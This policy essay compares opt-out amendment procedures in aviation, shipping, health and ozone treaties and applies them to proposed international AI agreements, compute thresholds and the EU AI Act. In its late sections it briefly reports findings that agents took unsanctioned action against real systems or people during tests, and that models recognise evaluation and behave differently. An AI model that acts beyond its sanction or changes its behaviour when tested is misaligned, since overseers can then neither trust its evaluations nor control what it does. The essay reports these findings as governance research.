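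Still, more than 180 parties accepted the health amendments when refusing would have had almost no consequences for them. Germany and Canada later withdrew their rejections without any threat of lost trade. The consequences of refusing seem to affect how long a refusal lasts more than whether a government sends one, and Finland's temporary objections are consistent with this.

Aviation does not fit this pattern well. A state that reports a weaker rule risks losing recognition for its pilots' licences or aircraft certificates. Many states depart from the standards anyway and do not report it. The risk of losing recognition therefore reduces the number of reports, but it may do much less to reduce the number of departures.

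### Small stakes and early compromise

Most amendments are also too minor to be worth a refusal, such as ICAO's two weather definitions and most changes to ships' equipment. In shipping, Marciniak found that governments very rarely object to the substance of an amendment. One exception was Malta, which did not accept the 2004 changes to the search and rescue convention. Those changes gave the state in charge of a rescue area the main responsibility for ensuring that survivors reach a safe place on land, which was a large commitment for a small island on a busy migration route.

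Whaling and the shipping climate rules support this explanation, because opponents with a lot to lose used the means available to them. The health amendments do not support it, because they were cautious and seven of the eleven governments that rejected them did not object to their content. The faster phase-out of refrigerants in 2007 was a large change that no government refused, but the ozone protocol gave governments no right to refuse it, and the agreement came with money.

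The last explanation is that governments settle their differences before the vote. Helfer observes that treaty bodies usually adopt changes by consensus when those changes will take effect by tacit acceptance. Where a treaty lets a majority adopt a change, it typically requires ratification afterwards. Few treaties do without both consensus and ratification, and even the ozone parties have relied on consensus. Helfer concluded in 2008 that nobody had yet tested such procedures on environmental problems where states were fundamentally divided.

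The 2025 shipping dispute has since provided one test, and the framework did not reach adoption. The whaling moratorium, to which four governments objected, was arguably an earlier test. Both cases suggest that opt-out procedures work smoothly largely because committees give way to strong opposition or drop the proposal.

In health, however, consensus did not prevent refusals. Consensus makes refusals less likely if the committee has changed the text to satisfy the doubters, but not if they have merely put off their decision.

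None of the four explanations accounts for refusals made for lack of time, such as Finland's and most of those in health. The number of refusals therefore depends partly on whether national parliaments can act before the deadline. Shortening the deadline to speed up the procedure may produce more refusals, even of changes that hardly anyone opposes.

### Bound without a vote

In many countries, a government must go to parliament to ratify a treaty but can accept an amendment without doing so, by not objecting. Parliament may therefore lose its check on amendments even though no one decided to remove it.

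This happened in Poland. Marciniak, who works at its foreign ministry, reports that for a long time Polish ministries generally ran no domestic procedure for amendments under tacit acceptance. Many officials believed they didn't need one. The amendments bound Poland internationally, but a treaty becomes part of Polish law only when the government publishes it in the Journal of Laws, the official gazette. Most of the amendments never appeared there, so citizens could not use the gazette to find out which rules their country had accepted.

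In 2015 the Polish government began to clear the backlog. It ratified the MARPOL amendments of 1985 to 2014 and the SOLAS amendments of 1988 to 2012 in two batches and published them in 2016. Translators had to work through long technical annexes, some of which later amendments had already replaced. Poland could not realistically have rejected the amendments by then, because it was already bound by them and rejecting an old one might have meant leaving the whole convention.

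Poland now tries to approve each amendment before the deadline for objections, but sometimes misses it. Cabinet approval is usually enough, so parliament still seldom votes. Marciniak describes the neglect as a fairly common problem in many countries. Croatia, Estonia, Finland and Germany also require domestic approval for amendments of this kind. Austria changed its constitution to deal with tacit acceptance, and the Netherlands has constitutional rules for it. Both were among the eleven countries that rejected the health amendments, because their parliaments had not yet approved them. A stronger parliamentary check can therefore make refusals more common, which some would see as a sign that the check works.

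Abashidze reports the criticism that states with few officials find it disproportionately hard to watch for amendments and object in time. Such a government may accept a rule against its own interests simply because it missed the notice. In shipping, the burden was apparent early. Brazil reported difficulties in applying the SOLAS amendments of 1981, and in the same year the IMO resolved that governments should propose amendments only where there was a "well-documented and compelling need".

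Large administrations struggle as well. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)545* gives the European Commission's reasons for proposing a new way to prepare the EU's positions at ICAO. The Commission complained that papers for Council decisions arrived late, deadlines for reporting differences were tight, and there were too many differences each year to settle a common position in time. It wanted EU governments to agree on guiding principles for several years at once and fill in the details as each standard came up. The EU has its own aviation safety agency to help with this work, unlike a country with only a handful of aviation lawyers.

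The low response to ICAO's consultations fits this picture, though it is weak evidence. Only 74 of 193 states commented on the draft weather definitions. The other 119 may have been content, indifferent or short of staff, and the response figures can't be used to distinguish these reasons. A low response to a minor amendment would not be alarming by itself, but a body that treats silence as consent cannot tell whether the silent states agree.

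### Three replies and how far they go

Defenders of opt-out rulemaking argue first that every state consented in advance when it joined the parent treaty. Helfer sets out this argument but doubts that it is enough. He cites the international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". In Tomuschat's view, a state that accepts a procedure does not thereby accept the content of the rules it later produces.

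Marciniak takes a position in between, arguing that the procedure is lawful because states have agreed to express consent through silence, but that they have not agreed to any particular amendment and should examine each one at home. This seems right, and suggests that advance consent means more when the subject is narrow. States that joined the ozone protocol knew that others might later tighten its limits on a few listed chemicals, whereas those that joined the Chicago Convention accepted a much more open-ended list of subjects.

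The next reply is that a state can still refuse. Pavel's survey *The ethics of state consent to international law* (2025) discusses the legal philosopher Samantha Besson, who defends opt-outs for democratic states. Besson argues that requiring consent helps small and weak states resist domination by powerful ones. To refuse at the IMO or WHO, a state only has to send a letter, which even a small ministry can write if it has read the notice. In aviation, the right to depart from a standard does not expire.

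Pavel doubts that an unlimited right to refuse protects sovereignty, because every other state has the same right. In the turbot dispute, for example, the EU's objection preserved its own freedom to fish but made it harder for Canada to protect a stock on which Canadian boats depended. For a small country with a shared resource, a binding rule on its larger neighbours may matter more than its own right to opt out. An ozone adjustment gives each party this protection because it binds all the others.

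Defenders of these procedures can also point out that governments in both shipping and aviation see a proposed amendment months before the vote. When the IMO was considering tacit acceptance in the early 1970s, some governments were uneasy because only certain states could sit on its Maritime Safety Committee. Amendments to the IMO's constitution in 1974 ended that restriction, but about four-fifths of ICAO's member states still have no seat on the Council that adopts its standards.

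Notifying governments of amendments is of limited use to the public, however. The Polish state evidently received the notices, but it did not publish the amendments in its official gazette. A government could fix much of this cheaply by publishing each notice, with a short explanation in the national language, when the period for refusal begins. Parliament could then ask the government to object to a change, without having to vote on every one.

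### Rules that are current only on paper

An opt-out procedure can keep the text of a rule up to date, but for the rule to be applied, governments must also put it into national law, train inspectors and check what companies do. The unpublished Polish amendments were current in international law but missing from Polish law. Similar gaps appeared in aviation, where ICAO required equipment that manufacturers could not supply in time, and in health, where seven years after the rules took effect most states had not confirmed that they had the required capacities.

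Binding more states may even widen this gap. Helfer describes a trade-off between participation and compliance. A rule that binds states without their specific agreement covers more of them, but those that did not want it have less reason to obey. In the boldest example, less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all 191 UN members to act against the financing of terrorism. The core duties came from a treaty that only four states had ratified. The Council also set up a committee to monitor what governments did, because the order alone would not stop the financing.

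Helfer argues that the trade-off depends on the problem. Binding every state has few drawbacks if each is better off complying as long as the others do. When two aircraft converge, for example, neither pilot gains by following a different rule about who turns. Limits on emissions or fish catches are harder, because each country gains by carrying on while the others hold back. Such limits also need incentives or enforcement, such as the ozone treaty's fund and trade restrictions, or port inspections for ships.

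A right to opt out might improve compliance by giving reluctant states a lawful alternative to breaking the rule. In separate work on flexible treaties, Helfer suggests that states can use such clauses to adjust commitments that prove too demanding. Norway, for example, hunts whales openly under an objection. But many states depart from ICAO standards without giving notice, which counts against this account. A right to opt out does little for compliance if a government does not know that its law falls short of the standard, or would rather not draw attention to it.

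Audits can narrow the gap. Abashidze describes how the IMO first offered its members voluntary audits of how they carry out its treaties, then made them compulsory from January 2016. EU law requires EU member states to take part. Shipping also has port inspections, which check individual ships rather than governments. ICAO has long audited its members too, but under the health regulations states still report largely on themselves.

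## How proposed AI agreements would change their own rules

Most proposals for an international AI agreement rely on a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model, and most of the people proposing them expect that threshold to go out of date. Some proposals don't specify who could change it, by what vote, or whether a government could refuse the change. The first proposals, in 2023, were mainly about which institutions the world needed. Some later drafts have detailed amendment clauses, which differ from one another as widely as those in agreements on aviation, health and chemical weapons.

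### Institutions before procedures

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) compared four possible bodies. The closest to ICAO was an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international safety standards, help governments carry them out and possibly monitor whether they did. The other three would build scientific consensus, widen access to advanced AI, or bring researchers together to work on safety. Ho and colleagues warned that international standard-setting is usually slow and suggested that the organisation work with faster expert bodies.

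Three of the same researchers also worked on *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023), which took ICAO and the IMO as models. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would be certified if its government held developers to the minimum standards. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. The United States similarly restricts airlines from countries with weak aviation regulators. The trade restrictions would make it expensive to stay outside the system, but the organisation would still need a procedure for revising its standards.

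Governments have since created forums and made voluntary commitments instead of setting up a body of this kind. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a largely Chinese group of experts, lists many of these efforts. The UN General Assembly agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can adopt binding rules. The United States promoted a network of national AI safety institutes, which test models together, and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

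The report's experts want a system centred on the UN and say the world still lacks an "agile and coordinated" way to respond to AI risks. They look for lessons in nuclear safety, climate science, trade and health. They cite the International Health Regulations as a legally binding framework, although eleven governments had refused its latest amendments four months earlier.

### Numbers that go out of date

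Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and inspectors can count chips more easily than anyone can predict a model's abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed various proposals to regulate models above a compute threshold. The thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Trager and colleagues had suggested 10^24.

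Better algorithms make any such threshold less strict over time. The review cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think governments should revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". That interval is shorter than the roughly three months governments have to disapprove an ICAO standard after the Council votes for it.

National lawmakers have usually given this job to an official or an agency. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, let the commerce secretary revise the figure. A California bill with the same initial threshold would have given that power to a state agency. An official can act much faster than a conference of states, but neither measure was in force long enough to need updating, because California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

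Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty, which would depend less on the exact compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The threshold would only identify models for closer inspection, and the institutes could presumably improve their tests without governments amending the treaty.

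This would give the institutes a lot of discretion, and their tests are not yet reliable enough to settle disputes. Rewording a question can noticeably change how well a model does on a test. The UK's institute has warned that tests cannot currently certify that a system is safe. A government would have good grounds to contest a test result that forced its leading company to stop work.

### Who could change what

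The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two other MIRI researchers, has a related draft treaty, whose Article XIV sets out how it could be amended. An earlier draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), would ban models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21.

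The table compares these three drafts with the Council of Europe's AI convention and the European Union's AI Act, which governments have already agreed.

| Text | Who changes technical limits and definitions | Who changes the main articles | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes the change | The Executive Council, by consensus | Any Council member, at first only the United States and China |
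| If Anyone Builds It | A technical secretariat, with a majority of the Executive Council | All parties | Any party for the articles, a majority of the Council for definitions |
| Miotti | A future agency; until then, a yearly conference reviews the limits | No procedure | Not specified |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Contains no numerical limits; definitions change like any other article | The organisation's Committee of Ministers, then all parties | Any party |
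| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | The European Commission | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU | The Parliament or the Council |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's Director-General proposes changes to definitions and monitoring rules. Each member of the Executive Council can veto them, but the draft sets no deadline. A change therefore seems to stand if neither the United States nor China vetoes it. This resembles an opt-out procedure, except that no other government has a right to refuse.

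If waiting would create a security risk, however, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the number of chips that owners may keep unmonitored, or the boundaries of banned research. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them by consensus, so any member can let one lapse by withholding its approval.

These limits also depend on one another. Owners could leave a cluster of chips unmonitored if it had no more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would reach the 10^22 threshold for approval in about a week and the banned level of 10^24 in about two years. If the technical body lowered the banned level to 10^23, the same chips could reach it in about 73 days, so the body might also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. The Director-General could make both changes immediately.

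The other parties have little say. They can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, and they may attend a review conference every three years. States without a seat on ICAO's Council at least elect it, and can disapprove its standards or depart from them. Under the AI draft, a government that objected could only leave the agreement, after giving a year's notice. It would have to give up its larger chip clusters or let inspectors see them destroyed. The remaining parties could still use sabotage or military force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

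Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to approve, and that any AI agreement would need the United States and China anyway. They expect the Council to grow if other countries have enough influence over AI to demand a seat. But each new member would also have a veto, so making the Council more representative would make the agreement harder to update.

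They also argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does protect the number in the text, but a fixed number can become less strict as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer who stayed just below 10^22 FLOP could train a model that would have needed about 8 × 10^22 FLOP at the start. To keep the same limit on ability, the technical body would have to cut the threshold to about 1.25 × 10^21 FLOP, and either Council member could veto the cut.

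The draft partly protects against this by restricting research into better algorithms, which should slow the loss. It also requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP. If China vetoed a lower ban, for example, the United States could still refuse individual runs between the two thresholds. The veto would do the most harm below 10^22 FLOP, where developers could train models without telling anyone.

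The If Anyone Builds It draft gives the other parties more power. Any party can propose an amendment to the main articles, and the parties formally consider it if at least a third of them agree to. Every party must then accept it, unless the Executive Council recommends it, in which case it passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets a 90-day period, but the AI draft does not let the other parties overrule an objector.

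A government's silence would therefore no longer block an amendment that the Council supported, but every government would keep a veto over changes to the articles. Changing definitions or methods of carrying out the treaty takes only a majority of the Council. Lowering a threshold might look like a change of definition, but a government whose companies had to shut down their largest projects could argue that it altered the purpose of the article and therefore needed an amendment. The clause does not name anyone to settle such a dispute.

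Miotti expects the limits to need frequent changes. Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them, and would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could adjust them. But the draft has no voting rule for these meetings and no article on amendments, and it leaves the agency's decision procedure to the later negotiations. If those negotiations failed, the parties would still have to review the limits, but could change them only under the general law of treaties. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it.

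### Loosening a limit

An agreement also needs a way to relax its limits if researchers find out how to develop AI safely. Miotti would let the future agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says that how to relax limits has received less attention than the limits themselves. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the treaty. They mostly dealt with one state wanting to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

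Finke's example is a compute limit that NATO's members and China agree to and then raise in stages. The condition for raising it should reflect the actual risk and be easy to check, but these aims conflict. Anyone can check whether an expiry date has passed, for instance, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend the waiting time preparing to expand, and lobby governments before they voted on an extension. A council of experts could judge the risk better, but governments might not accept its judgement, since one might worry mainly about unemployment and another about losing control of AI systems.

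Finke recommends combining a fixed period with a new organisation that the parties would set up at the start. When the period ended, the organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. This would give researchers time to learn more before anyone has to define "safe". But governments would have to sign up before they knew the conditions, so their consent would be fairly weak.

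Partly for this reason, Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The quickest company to build one of the largest data centres took about that long, so a party could respond in time if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Miotti would require six months' notice and Scher and colleagues twelve, during which inspectors would make sure that the departing state could no longer train dangerous systems. A short notice period may persuade more governments to join, but a government that loses an argument over a new threshold could also soon leave and be free of every other limit.

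### A convention that every party must agree to amend

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first legally binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 28, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), covers amendments. An amendment can come from any party, the parties' conference or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments. If the committee approves the amendment, it goes to the parties and enters into force thirty days after all of them have accepted it.

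This is the strictest form of explicit acceptance, because one government that never replied could delay an amendment indefinitely. A party cannot accept an amendment for itself alone or opt out of one that the others want.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes Article 28 as mainly a route for fairly minor procedural and technical changes. Governments could make major changes through separate amending protocols. Every party must accept an amendment, a rule meant to give all of them an equal part in the decision and keep the convention the same for everyone. The rule would prevent a repeat of what happened with the health regulations, when three versions were in force at once, but it applies the slowest procedure to the kind of changes that other treaties handle by tacit acceptance. The clause may be partly a matter of habit, because the final clauses mostly follow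 the organisation's standard wording for treaties. In 1988 its members refused to add opt-out provisions to an earlier version of that wording.

The convention needs a fast procedure for changing its rules less than a treaty with a compute limit would, because it has no thresholds or lists of tests. It gives governments broad duties, such as taking appropriate measures to promote the reliability of AI systems, and leaves the details to them. It also covers AI systems from design to retirement, which the drafters hoped would let it deal with future risks as well as present ones. Such duties go out of date slowly, but it is hard to show that a government has broken one.

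The convention's definition of an AI system, for example, could go out of date. The drafters took it from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, which had revised its definition in November 2023. If the OECD changed the wording again, the convention would keep the old version until every party accepted an amendment. In the meantime, the parties' conference could recommend how to interpret the definition.

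Safety rules for the most capable models would probably need a new agreement anyway. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, but states would have to join those separately.

Joining the convention has also taken time. The EU signed on the day it opened for signature and ratified more than twenty months later, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Canada, Israel and Japan had signed but not ratified by mid-2026, according to Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

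The convention lets each party change how it applies the rules to private companies. Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or take other suitable measures, and it can amend that declaration at any time. The European Commission proposed that the EU declare that it would apply the principles through its AI Act. The EU could then change what it requires of companies by amending that act, without asking the other parties.

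### How the EU can move its threshold

The AI Act has a faster procedure for its compute threshold. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, unless it can show that the model does not present such risks. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or chips have become more efficient.

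The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure by which it can change limited parts of an EU law. The procedure in Article 97 has four steps:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states.
2. It adopts the new threshold and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit.
3. Either body can object within three months, and either can extend the period by another three.
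4. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law in all 27 member states.

If the Commission gave notice on 1 March 2027, the threshold could enter into force in early June, or in early September if the Parliament or the Council asked for more time. It could enter into force sooner if both told the Commission they would not object. The Parliament could block it by a majority of all its members, and the Council could block it by a qualified majority, a weighted vote of governments. A single government cannot block the change or exempt itself.

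Under this opt-out procedure, a change can be blocked for everyone, but no government can exempt itself, as with some IMO limits on liability for oil spills. Governments accept this more easily in the EU because they have already agreed to be bound by laws they voted against, and EU courts can enforce those laws. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time.

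The EU has also shown that it can amend the Act itself fairly quickly. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and they were made by a regulation dated 8 July 2026, European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and was to take effect three days later. The process took about eight months, half the time the IMO usually allows between adopting a MARPOL amendment and its entry into force.

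Those changes were meant to simplify how the Act is carried out, partly to benefit companies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's guide, shows that the Act's support for innovation now focuses on somewhat larger firms as well as small ones. A fast procedure can therefore reduce the burden on companies as easily as increase it.

Under Article 51, the Commission can also raise or lower the compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but as more companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission may prefer to raise it so that the extra duties fall only on the most capable models. Either change would become law unless the Parliament or the Council objected.

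## Testing an opt-out procedure on AI safety standards

This example applies the procedure to an invented standard, with specific dates and votes. Suppose a fictional international AI agency requires developers to run a listed set of tests before they release any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for a tendency to act outside instructions. Developers must give the results to their national authority. The agency adopts the standard on 1 November 2025, a past date that allows a comparison with AI progress since then.

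### Three timetables

The table applies the usual schedules for ICAO standards, health amendments and MARPOL amendments. The last column assumes that the agency adopts a new version every November.

| Timetable | Last day to refuse | Binding from | Age of the text in force, with yearly revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 February 2026 | 1 March 2026 in law; states must apply it from 1 July 2026 | 8 to 20 months |
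| Health | 1 September 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 12 to 24 months |
| MARPOL | 1 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 16 to 28 months |

The health date assumes the agency sends its notice on the day of the vote. WHO took 110 days to send its notice in 2024, and the same delay would move the date to 19 February 2027.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. By then states would have been applying the standard for four months on the aviation timetable and for eight days on the health timetable. On the MARPOL timetable, the standard would not have become binding for almost another four months.

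The index measures commercial usefulness, not danger, and one benchmark can rise faster than AI in general. But in October 2025 agents were failing 97 percent of ordinary freelance jobs, so people writing tests then might not have worried much about what an agent could do during the test itself. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). A list of tests written in 2025 could easily have lacked rules for containing the models.

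These dates also exclude the time needed for drafting. If the experts had worked at the pace of ICAO's weather definitions, they would have had to start their first review in June 2023 to be ready for a vote in November 2025. At the pace of the airliner-tracking rule that followed the loss of flight MH370, they could have started in December 2024. Ordinary industry standards are no quicker to change. Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the International Organization for Standardization typically revises its standards every five years, although a committee can start earlier.

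### How the threshold and the tests would age

The threshold would start going out of date at once. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP on the day of the vote would take about 2.3 × 10^25 when the standard took effect sixteen months later. At the fast end, it would take about 4.3 × 10^23. On the aviation timetable, with eight months between the vote and the date the standard applies, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 2 to 15.

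Yearly revisions would not fully solve this. On the MARPOL timetable, each version would be 28 months old on its last day in force, and its threshold would by then be about thirteen times too high, even at the slow rate. The estimates also vary so widely that the agency could not simply calculate the right threshold for a future date.

Meanwhile, the threshold would cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10^26 FLOP at two in April 2025, and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. A national authority might manage to review two sets of test results but struggle with eighty, so it could press for a higher threshold even as better algorithms gave it reason to lower the threshold.

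A fast opt-out procedure is of little use if the body in charge doesn't start it, as the EU has already found. Its procedure for changing the AI Act's threshold is faster than most of the international ones, and by July 2025 officials and experts widely saw the figure of 10^25 FLOP as outdated. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Nine months later the European Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

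Some changes in AI would also make a compute threshold obsolete, whatever number it was set at. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing compute threshold counts only the calculations used to train a model and ignores those used to run it (inference). A developer can stay below the threshold and still get frontier abilities by letting a smaller model compute for longer on each task, or by fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). The agency would need the power to change what the threshold measures as well as its number.

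It would be harder to predict when the tests would go out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Tests also become less useful as scores rise, and keeping the questions private does not seem to make them last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of about 60 benchmarks, found no meaningful difference between public and private ones in how far scores had bunched together at the top. Nobody has shown that tests are going out of date faster than they used to, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this as an open question. But the field has no agreed way to declare a test out of date (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026), so the agency would have to invent one.

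### Who could block it

In shipping, parties with half the world's merchant tonnage can block a rule. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a threshold of half the world's AI compute. The largest ship register has about 17 percent of the tonnage, so blocking a rule on tonnage alone takes at least four governments. A single government could probably block an AI standard under the compute threshold.

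Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses customs records in *Geopolitics of AI* to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) gets similar results by counting the power capacity of data centres built for AI. Ownership follows a similar pattern. Epoch AI reports that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5 percent. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) includes different figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state research institute.

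| Measure | United States | China | Who could block with half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | The United States alone |
| Power capacity of AI data centres | 67% in 2024, 73% in 2030 on announced plans | 5% in 2030 on announced plans | The United States alone |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | The United States alone |
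| "Intelligent computing capacity", Chinese institute | 31% | 39% | Neither alone, both together |

The Chinese institute probably counts a wider range of machines. Western figures for China are also incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats those it uses as lower bounds. But the US share of compute by location would fall below half only if other countries had hidden compute equal to more than 44 percent of the known world total. If all of it were in China, China would have over five times as much compute as Epoch AI has found there. Smuggled chips could not make up the difference, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that they account for about a third of China's compute.

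The American share of the world's AI compute is also unlikely to drop below half soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent, which leaves the United States with 69 percent. The others' combined 31 percent would be too little to block a rule on compute.

Counting states would reverse this. In an agency with 193 members, blocking a standard would take 65 governments if the threshold were a third of the parties, as under MARPOL, or 97 if it were a majority, as at ICAO. The United States and China would have two votes between them. They could also lose the vote on adoption, since a two-thirds majority is 129 governments, nearly all of which would have no leading developer.

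If the United States refused the testing standard, the compute clause would make the standard fail for all parties. Without the clause, and with a right of individual exit, the standard would bind the other parties but cover at most 28 percent of the world's AI compute. That coverage is poor, but there would still be a working set of tests that the United States could adopt later. A compute clause therefore seems a mistake unless the agency sets the threshold well above the American share, in which case no realistic group of objectors could reach it without the United States.

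Compute is an imperfect measure of influence. Epoch AI notes that most of it probably doesn't go to the leading AI laboratories, because other companies use it to serve customers. The measure also understates China's importance. Finke cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are around seven months behind the best American ones. With a tenth of the compute, China could not block a rule, but a standard that left out its developers would miss those closest behind the American leaders.

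A double majority like the ozone treaty's would give the United States and China each a veto. The agency would require a majority of the states that host leading developers and a majority of the rest, and because there are only two host states, a majority of them means both. The rule would begin to work as intended only if a third country also hosted a leading developer.

### No treaty to build on

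The most immediate objection is that states have no parent treaty to put the procedure in, and the state with the most compute doesn't want one. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the American president's refusal on 19 November. Two months earlier, during the UN General Assembly, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI while the United States opposed regulating it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

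Other governments have kept trying. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), several affirmed a common responsibility to make advanced AI safe. The EU is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections will make one easier to reach (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot make binding rules. If the new board worked the same way, it would have no use for an opt-out procedure.

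The strongest support for this objection comes from shipping. The IMO could use tacit acceptance for ship safety only after states had joined a new SOLAS convention, which took more than five years to enter into force. AI negotiators can't easily use an existing treaty instead. WHO's opt-out power covers five subjects, none of them AI, and ICAO's catch-all clause is limited to air navigation.

The ozone talks offer a partial answer. In 1985 governments were too unsure of the problem to agree on limits, so they signed a convention that mainly committed them to research, and added the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke doubts that AI developers would wait long enough for this approach to work, and would put restrictions in place from the start. But a short treaty that set up an agency, required members to report incidents and contained an opt-out procedure for later standards would commit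 doubtful governments to less. A group of willing states could start with such a treaty and get practice in revising standards, though few of the developers would be under their jurisdiction.

### The states that could gain most by refusing

The right to opt out of a rule appeals most to those with the most to gain from ignoring it. In whaling these were the countries with whaling fleets, and in the turbot dispute it was the EU. In AI they would be the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty other jurisdictions, including the EU, and describe them all as having to govern models built by companies they can neither license nor tax.

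How much a state would gain by opting out depends on the rule. A ban on larger training runs would erode the leading country's lead, so that country would have a strong reason to opt out. The invented standard only requires tests and a report. If the tests took a month, an American company seven months ahead of its closest Chinese rival would still be about six months ahead, even if the rival skipped them. This kind of standard should therefore draw fewer refusals than a ban. But the United States rejected the health amendments even though they were cautious, so this expectation may not hold.

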